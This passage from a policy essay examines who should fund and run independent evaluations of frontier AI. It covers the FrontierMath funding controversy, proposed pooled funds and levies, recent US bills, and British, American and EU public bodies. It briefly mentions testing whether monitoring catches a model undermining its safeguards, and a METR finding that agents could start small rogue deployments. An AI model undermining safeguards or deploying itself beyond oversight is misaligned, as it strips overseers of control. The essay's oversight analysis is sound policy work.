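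Apollo Research has a different commercial interest because it sells a monitoring product, Watcher. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for a team of six to spend four months inside OpenAI checking, among other things, whether monitoring would catch a model that tried to undermine its own safeguards. Apollo stands to gain if customers come to think they need more monitoring, so any commercial bias here might lead it to overstate risks. People who worry about developer-paid evaluation usually worry about leniency, but an evaluator with something else to sell could err in either direction. Having a product to sell has not stopped Apollo from criticising OpenAI publicly. In December it complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

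Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week project. OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends devices and a workspace. This is a workable compromise for a short pilot, because the developer bears the costs that only arise on its premises and donors pay the people who make the judgements. It would be harder to sustain with a permanent team at every developer, because donors would have to fund all the salaries.

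Some commercial evaluators try to reassure outsiders through their legal form. Humane Intelligence, an AI testing company whose chief executive signed the Forum's letter, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. This status gives directors more freedom to put that purpose ahead of profit, but shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and no one treats that as sufficient reason to let it evaluate itself.

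### FrontierMath

The best-documented problem with developer funding involved a nonprofit, Epoch AI. In November 2024, it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new mathematics problems. Leaving the problems unpublished was meant to keep them out of models' training data. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, and it used the result in its marketing.

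OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to most of them. An Epoch AI contractor noted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper had not acknowledged OpenAI's support. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

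Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding quiet until the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a slightly different account. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's role. Epoch AI asked before it announced the benchmark in November, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the funding, but explained only after the complaints that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

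OpenAI's contract kept the public from knowing about the sponsorship, but it allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI was therefore responsible for much of what they didn't know, and it admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

The episode shows that a developer could pay for a supposedly independent test, hold most of the answers and control when the public learned of its role, and that Epoch AI's nonprofit status did not prevent this. It is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, or that Epoch AI made the benchmark easier or altered a score to please its sponsor. Epoch AI was free to test any model and publish the results. But even if OpenAI never misused the solutions, it could not prove this, and outsiders had to take its word.

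Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 of the problems from OpenAI. It was still finalising that set when it published its explanation, after the o3 result. The idea is sound, since a model that had memorised answers should do noticeably worse on the 50 problems than on the other 250. But 50 problems is a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points, so only a gap of more than about 13 points would be strong evidence that something was wrong.[^1] The check could expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage. OpenAI would still receive the statements of the 50 problems, and could practise on similar ones.

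Epoch AI changed its practice as well as the benchmark. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agree to take part, and to publish this information proactively. It made these promises while accepting more money from OpenAI for an additional set of harder problems. Accepting the money is defensible because Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for the original set, and without a developer's money a benchmark of that size might not have existed. However, the new rules did not change who owned the original problems, and Epoch AI still needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

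[^1]: The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or about 6.7 percentage points. The usual 95% threshold is roughly twice that. The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally difficult.

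## The case for a pooled fund or levy

A pooled fund would split up the kind of power that OpenAI had over FrontierMath. Several developers pay into one account, and a third party uses the money to choose and pay the evaluators. If the law requires developers to pay, the arrangement is a levy. A developer that dislikes a report can complain, but it can't punish the evaluator by hiring someone else next year.

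The main purpose of a pooled fund or levy is to stop evaluators from competing on leniency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses credit ratings as a cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. The US government had officially designated these agencies, but that offered little protection while banks could still choose their agency. Under a pooled fund, an evaluator gains nothing from a reputation for leniency, because the developers it evaluates don't assign the work. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives this argument some support. Pollution auditors there reported more truthfully under a scheme that included central payment and random assignment.

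A pool could also commission an annual cross-company study like METR's Frontier Risk Report. If every developer has to contribute, a careful company is at no disadvantage against a rival that would rather skip evaluation. The fund's income would grow with the industry and would not depend on foundations' interest.

Pooling alone, however, only frees an evaluator from dependence on any one developer. If contributions are voluntary, the developers can still withhold money together, or one large contributor can leave. Meta voluntarily put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the first six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta couldn't take the money back after a ruling it disliked, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on the company to top up the trust. Under a levy, a developer that wants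 to stop paying has to persuade legislators to change the law.

### How the money would move

The published designs differ first on what to charge. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that each company voluntarily contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The contribution would rise automatically with capital spending. But a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, so the cloud company could end up paying instead.

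A charge on revenue would cover that developer, but not one that gives its models away or keeps its most dangerous model for internal use. Google would also have to work out how much of its search income comes from AI. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee based on the expected work, with bands that reflect the number of model families, how much they change, the access needed and the complexity of the tests. Smaller companies would pay less. This comes closest to charging each developer for the work it causes, but it gives developers a reason to describe big changes as small ones.

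In this design, developers pay in advance, and a separate fund administrator holds the money. The administrator is part of the body that licenses evaluators but is governed separately, with no role for developers or evaluators. Part of the money goes into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto work paid for from this reserve, which matters because both might prefer that nobody repeat the first test.

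The administrator then invites licensed evaluators to bid, each with a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A committee rejects plans that fall short on expertise or security before comparing prices. Its members serve fixed terms and recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or runs a competition under published rules.

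The developer can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't request the one it prefers. If it refuses a request for information, it has to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If it disputes the findings, a second group of evaluators reviews them at the reserve's expense, and anything still unresolved stays on the record. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding documents.

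The fund also needs oversight. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Outside accountants would audit the fund every year, and the results would be public.

The scheme is least convincing in how it rewards good work. The administrator never sees the findings and pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones and has followed its plan, with no bonus for a clean result or for a long list of failures. This removes the temptation to please anybody, but an evaluator that faithfully carries out a mediocre plan still gets paid in full. The pressure to do better comes from the licensing body, which would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations and pass its verdicts to the committee that assigns the next ones. If those reviews came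 to check only paperwork, evaluators would work on improving their paperwork rather than their evaluations.

The procedure could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading labs release a model about every two months on average, and a round of bidding, an objection and an arbitration might easily take longer. Instead, an administrator could assign an evaluator to a developer for a year or two at a time. That would fit Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to rotate evaluators after a set period.

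Two of the four people who wrote the more detailed plan work for Humane Intelligence, which could bid for this work. They also want to extend the work from frontier models to AI in everyday use, which would enlarge the market. But several of the rules they propose would cost evaluators money, including a ban on selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a third design, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The money would come from a fee that companies opt into.

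| Design | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie | Leading developers, with some donations | No | The fund, under an independent nonprofit |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Developers, and later companies that use AI | Yes | A committee that the fund administrator engages |
| Federation of American Scientists | Companies that opt in | No | A federal clearinghouse |

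An opt-in scheme is easier to start because it can begin with willing developers. But the developers most in need of scrutiny are probably the least likely to join.

### What a levy would raise

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A levy of 0.1% on that would raise $100 million a year from two companies. (Annualised revenue multiplies a recent period's sales up to a full year, so a levy on what the companies actually received during 2026 would raise less.)

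The levy would raise a lot of money for this field. METR's new commitments would come to $35.5 million a year over two years, so the levy could support almost three organisations of that size. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, had £66 million a year (roughly $90 million), according to Brundage and colleagues. These figures support their remark that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing.

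Developers could object to a levy on several grounds, but at this rate cost is a weak one. Anthropic's share of the Accenture partnership, at about $200 million a year, is twice what the levy would collect from both companies.

However, the fund's income would fall in a slump. If revenue fell by a third, to about $67 billion, the levy would raise $67 million. The $33 million shortfall is close to METR's whole annual income in the example above. Evaluators would have to lay off staff just as developers under financial pressure might be tempted to cut corners on safety.

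The charging formula can soften this. The table assumes that revenue was $50 billion, $75 billion and $100 billion in three successive years and then fell by a third. The growth figures are invented for the example.

| Formula | Income in the peak year | Income after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the current year's revenue | $100 million | $67 million |
| 0.1% of average revenue over three years | $75 million | $81 million |
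| A fixed $100 million budget, divided by share of revenue | $100 million | $100 million |

With averaging, the fund's income rises in the year of the slump because a weak year has dropped out of the calculation, but it lags behind in a boom, when developers are releasing more models and the fund most needs to grow. A fixed budget is the steadiest option and is close to how the PCAOB works. The SEC approves a budget, and the PCAOB then divides most of the cost among listed companies according to their market value. In the example, a fixed budget would raise the effective rate from 0.1% to 0.15% after the fall, so developers would pay a larger share of their revenue when they could least afford it.

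A reserve helps with any of these formulas. A fund that had saved a year's income could cover a one-third fall in income for three years. In a crash, capital spending would probably be a worse base for the levy than revenue, because a company can cancel a data centre faster than its customers cancel their subscriptions.

### Insurers and customers as payers

Brundage and colleagues list several other alternatives to developers paying their own auditors: insurers could pay, regulators could run a pool, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors could contribute. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is so little evidence on how well each would work, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

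Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money if an evaluator understates a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible evaluations. This would matter only if developers faced large claims when their AI caused harm, so Koivula and Tlaie also want clear liability laws.

However, insurers cap their losses. An insurer that has sold a developer $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so it has little reason to pay for research that distinguishes the two. The premium could be a good guide to the risk of faulty customer-service agents but a poor one to the risk of a loss of control, which most worries many people in this field. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they were probably sympathetic to insurance.

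Businesses that buy AI also want the truth about it, but mostly about how it performs in their own work. A hospital might pay to learn whether a model misreads scans. It would care much less whether the developer monitors its internal agents, and it would be tempted to let other hospitals pay. A pool run by a regulator avoids these problems and is hard to distinguish from a levy.

### The bills

Legislators have shown more interest in licensing evaluators than in changing who pays them. Most of the new bills concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses to check AI against set criteria. In the version promoted by the advocacy group Fathom, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, governments set the safety standards, and developers opt in to verification by a competitive market of licensed organisations. In return, they get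 a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Kalkar and colleagues list the American measures as they stood in October 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation of IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
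| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licences from the attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits by IVOs licensed by CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Twice-yearly assessments of very large developers by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |

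None of these measures, as described, sets up a pooled fund. In effect, California's SB 813 adopts the existing developer-paid model and adds a licence. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. No company has to use an IVO. The law takes effect on January 1, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for designation. CIO Dive reports that the companion registry will have its own independence standards for auditors.

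Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory and requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of the frontier companies. But Kalkar and colleagues found no authority named to approve the auditors. Someone will have to decide whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer's fees is financially independent of that developer. This would be much easier to decide if a pooled fund paid the auditors.

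The federal FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of the bills. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act. Its backers include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it sets requirements according to a developer's size, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI also supports it.

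The FRONTIER Act has support but has not yet come to a vote. In August, a Democratic lawmaker was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as only introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

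Some of these measures also offer legal benefits that could make a lenient evaluation valuable. In Connecticut's pilot, verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The Great American AI Act would shield IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so an injured person might struggle to sue a careless evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. California was more careful, allowing courts to consider an audit without letting it settle the case.

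### Two industries that police themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join and pay fees, which depend partly on its revenue. FINRA writes rules and examines its members. It can fine or expel a firm, and suspend or bar individual brokers. Members can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to the courts, and the SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

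Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed in July 2026 that a US standards body for AI should follow this model. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say they think it could work but that much depends on the details. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Even so, the three writers report continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a retired executive with a large shareholding might count as a public member but still think like a broker.

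FINRA has also missed large frauds. In 2009, a committee of its board examined how it had handled Allen Stanford, whose companies sold investors billions of dollars in fraudulent certificates of deposit. Staff had received several warnings years earlier but hadn't pursued them properly, partly because they doubted that offshore certificates counted as securities. An AI body with authority over released models might likewise hesitate to investigate a model that a developer uses only in-house.

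In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably also need a government agency to review its decisions.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies much more on peer pressure. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members' dues fund it, and utility executives dominate its board. Teams that include staff on loan from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

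INPO can't fine a utility or close a reactor, so its influence comes from embarrassment and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can do both. In 1987, the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's severe criticism of the utility's management then helped push out the top executives.

INPO doesn't publish its grades or plant reports. This secrecy encourages utilities to be frank, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the institute is strict. Its inspections also failed to prevent one of the industry's worst near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, a problem both INPO and the federal regulator had failed to catch.

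The utilities also had unusual reasons to police one another. Most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed all their reactors. AI developers share the second reason to some extent, since the Hugging Face incident put the whole industry under pressure. But they compete fiercely, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI letting Anthropic's engineers inspect its next training run. FINRA is the better model for AI because its membership is compulsory and it has an outside supervisor.

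### Objections

Whoever controls the fund's board controls every evaluator that relies on the fund, so capturing the board would be worth more than capturing any single evaluator. Keeping developers off the board, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, deals with only part of the danger. Evaluators have an interest in more evaluation, whether or not it is useful, because the fund pays them. People with a shared view of AI risk could also steer the money towards their own research, a realistic worry in a field where so many people know each other.

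The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, offers a partial remedy. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both are independent of the sponsors. Nguyen and colleagues want a firmer division, with industry paying for shared testing tools and no AI company money going into writing the safety standards. They would also tie multiyear funding to model access in the same agreement, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This fills a gap in the case for a pool, because money alone doesn't secure access.

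Competition law is more of a problem for a voluntary fund than for a levy. Rival companies may generally pay for a joint safety project, but meetings about the budget could turn into talks about release dates, and large developers could agree on fees or standards that keep small ones out. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund. That helps, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the founders a lot of influence over the rules. If a legislature set the fee and the exemptions for small companies, the developers would have much less to agree on among themselves.

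Licensing can also start a race to the bottom if developers still choose among the licensed evaluators. An IVO known for strictness may lose customers even if it keeps its licence. If several states issue licences, evaluators could apply wherever the criteria are easiest, and developers could display the result as though all licences were equal. Central assignment is a good answer to the first problem, but the second needs a common minimum standard. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards, but if they were weak, they could override stricter state ones.

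That leaves the question of who licenses the licensers. Desai, whose own firm would need such a licence, raised a version of this question when she criticised the White House Accord. Brundage and colleagues would give the job to their "auditor of auditors". That body is modelled on the PCAOB, which failed to keep its own inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the large accounting firms the PCAOB inspects, hired some of its staff and obtained secret lists of the audits it planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An AI licensing body that relied on surprise checks would need to keep its lists from the firms it inspects.

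Adding another private body on top would only move the problem up a level. The chain has to end with someone developers can't hire or dismiss, which in practice means a public authority. However, the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. A levy could therefore free evaluators from the companies but leave them indirectly dependent on the president.

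## The case for evaluation by the state

If private evaluators need a public authority above them anyway, the state could do some of the evaluating itself. A legislature can give state evaluators the right to enter a company and demand its records, which a charity or consultancy can't acquire through competence and honesty alone. Government scientists with security clearance can compare the information a model provides about pathogens or cyberattacks with secret information about real weapons and attacks. A tax-funded body also doesn't risk losing a client over a harsh report.

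The best argument, though, is democratic accountability. An evaluator can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody make a weapon, but somebody else has to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, argues that such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. Voters can remove a government, however clumsily, but they have no say over METR's board or Accenture's directors.

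### The British, American and European bodies

The law behind a public body determines how many of these advantages it has. Of the three main bodies in late 2026, only the EU's has legal power over developers.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Money | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | About €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 |
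| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Room for perhaps 40 on that budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision | Commission decision and the EU's AI Act |
| Right of access | None | None | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Who can remove its head | Ministers and senior civil servants | The commerce secretary | The Commission |
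| Who can cut its money | The Treasury and Parliament | Congress | The European Parliament and member governments |

AISI has the most money for testing. DSIT, the science ministry that ran it until July, had planned to cut the institute's budget slightly from its 2025/26 level of £66 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million, which more than reverses the cut. If the institute spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year.

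But AISI can't make a developer show it anything. The MPs concluded that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to new models before release, information about incidents, or any action when it disagrees with a company about safety. Events that September support their conclusion. Early in the month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

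The government has since insisted that the arrangement works. In *USA*, a written question and answer of December 3 (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Foreign Office maintained that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That may well be true of most models, but the developers decide which ones the institute misses. Ministers have been slow to commit to changing this. In September, the AI minister told the committee only that he was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration (Narayan, 2026). On November 30, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

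Parliament has had similar trouble. In November, the committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. A legal right of access would settle this kind of dispute. A public inspector could read the whole report without anybody publishing it, so Anthropic's worry about competitors would no longer be a reason to deny the state access.

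But a British statute might not achieve much alone. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching everywhere else first. Such a condition works better in a market that developers need to sell in.

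The United States is such a market, but CAISI is the weakest of the three bodies on paper. The Commerce Department created it without an act of Congress, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it the same way. It has access to models only because developers have agreed to provide it. Its 2024 budget was about an eighth of what AISI now gets each year, and at a full cost of $250,000 a person, would have paid for 40 people and no computing. CAISI's advantage is that it can consult the rest of the federal government, including weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies that would tell a private evaluator very little.

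The EU AI Office has enforcement powers that the other two lack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Office does this work on its behalf. The Commission normally starts by demanding documents. If these don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its API or to the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can also restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

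The Office's powers are uncertain over models that a developer uses only in-house, where many specialists see the greatest danger, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. METR's finding that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment concerned this kind of internal use. The Office also has duties besides testing models, and some of its staff promote European AI. It buys some of its technical expertise from outside.

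### Political control

In July 2026, the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The same department also took on AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A bad result from AISI could therefore embarrass the department that runs it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention.

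A government also wants its own AI industry to prosper. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented one package as both helping home-grown AI firms expand and protecting the country from threats. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit whose job includes promoting growth through AI. She may argue usefully for caution there, but the two posts tie the evaluator to the government's plans for growth.

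Public funding doesn't keep developers' resources out either. The government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to twice that in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is separate from AISI, and if the companies' share is mostly model access, the laboratory may have no other way to get it. Still, a laboratory that relies on two developers for most of its resources has some of the same problems as a charity with one dominant donor. Public bodies can also have personal ties to developers. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, planned to keep that post while lobbying for Anthropic.

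Ministers listen to an evaluator that is close to them, which is a large benefit. AISI wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI, and he asked it to publish the letter on the day he called for an international agreement. A charity would have struggled to get that much attention. But a prime minister could also ask AISI to keep such a letter private.

Britain has partly solved this problem in economic forecasting. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official forecasts, has a founding statute, and the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. AISI could have the same protection. Such protection would be harder to arrange in the United States, where the courts have been widening the president's power to remove officials. Favouritism is less of a problem in the EU because few of the frontier developers are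 European, though the Commission might hesitate to impose a large fine if it feared a trade dispute with Washington.

### Nine auditing regimes

Not every evaluation needs a public body. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They scored each industry on up to seven conditions: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much the public cares, how few companies dominate the market, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are.

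The researchers used rough proxies for these conditions, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and auditors' salaries for the rarity of their skills. They scored each condition 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, and averaged the scores. For seven of the regimes they also estimated how many auditing staff the public body had, and how many it would have if its industry were the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year.

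| What the auditors check | Average score | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | – | – |
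| Risk of financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the stakes were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

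From this, Stein and colleagues derived a three-step logic for AI:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive and claims are hard to verify, the auditor should be a public body or somebody whom a public body appoints.
2. If the audit is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
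3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

Stein and colleagues would have a public body take part directly when an evaluator has to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. A mistake could kill many people, the method is not standard, and the results could serve as instructions for a terrorist. In their view, a private auditor could check whether a developer's staff follow its written risk policy, under public supervision, because other industries have done similar work for decades. They would also leave many standard benchmarks to the market, since these need no access to the model's internals.

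This division of work is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured who does the auditing, not how well the auditors do it. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation shows that a regime can score high on public involvement and still leave the company to check itself when it matters. The US regulator delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people.

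For AI, the average score could be anywhere from 1.7, about the same as the power grid, to 2.86, which is higher than nuclear cybersecurity. The result depends on how remote people think the catastrophic risks are. The upper half of the range now looks more reasonable because, since 2024, agents have attacked outside systems and METR has judged small rogue deployments plausible.

### Finding the staff

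Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for AI, and that a deep investigation of a single threat might take up to a dozen. The scaled figures behind the estimate of hundreds are unreliable. The nuclear estimate multiplies a real team of 40 by at least 31, and as the researchers acknowledge, an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, has grown much faster than the number of frontier developers since the estimate was made. Even so, AISI's hundred or so technical staff only put it at the bottom of the estimated range, and CAISI's 2024 budget would not have paid for half that many.

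Pay is as much of an obstacle for a government as for a charity, since civil service scales stop far below what developers offer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly reduced the gap by adding a technical allowance to ordinary salaries, and has advertised senior posts at up to £145,000. It lists former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its senior staff, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among its advisers. This suggests that a public body can attract excellent people if its work is interesting enough, though it may not be able to hire hundreds of them this way, or keep them.

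Procurement rules can delay evaluation by the state. Public bodies usually have to hold an open competition before they hire outside experts, and the model that prompted a tender could easily be replaced before the tender is complete. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under framework agreements, which set the terms in advance so that an agency can call people in at short notice. This would remove most of the delay, provided the agency signs the agreements before it needs the experts.

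### Who should write the tests

One organisation can design a test and another can run it. In the Oxford-led paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish four ways to get new tests: a public institute can write them, write them jointly with contractors, pay others to write them independently, or leave the job to AI developers. They propose nine criteria for choosing among these options.

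Four of the criteria concern the risk that the test addresses: the expertise it calls for, whether the designers need classified information, how urgent it is, and what incentives the designers have. If the harm could come soon and no good test exists, the quickest capable organisation should write one. The worse the potential harm, the more the designer needs to care about preventing it, and if both developers and private evaluators have reasons to want a mild result, the state should do more.

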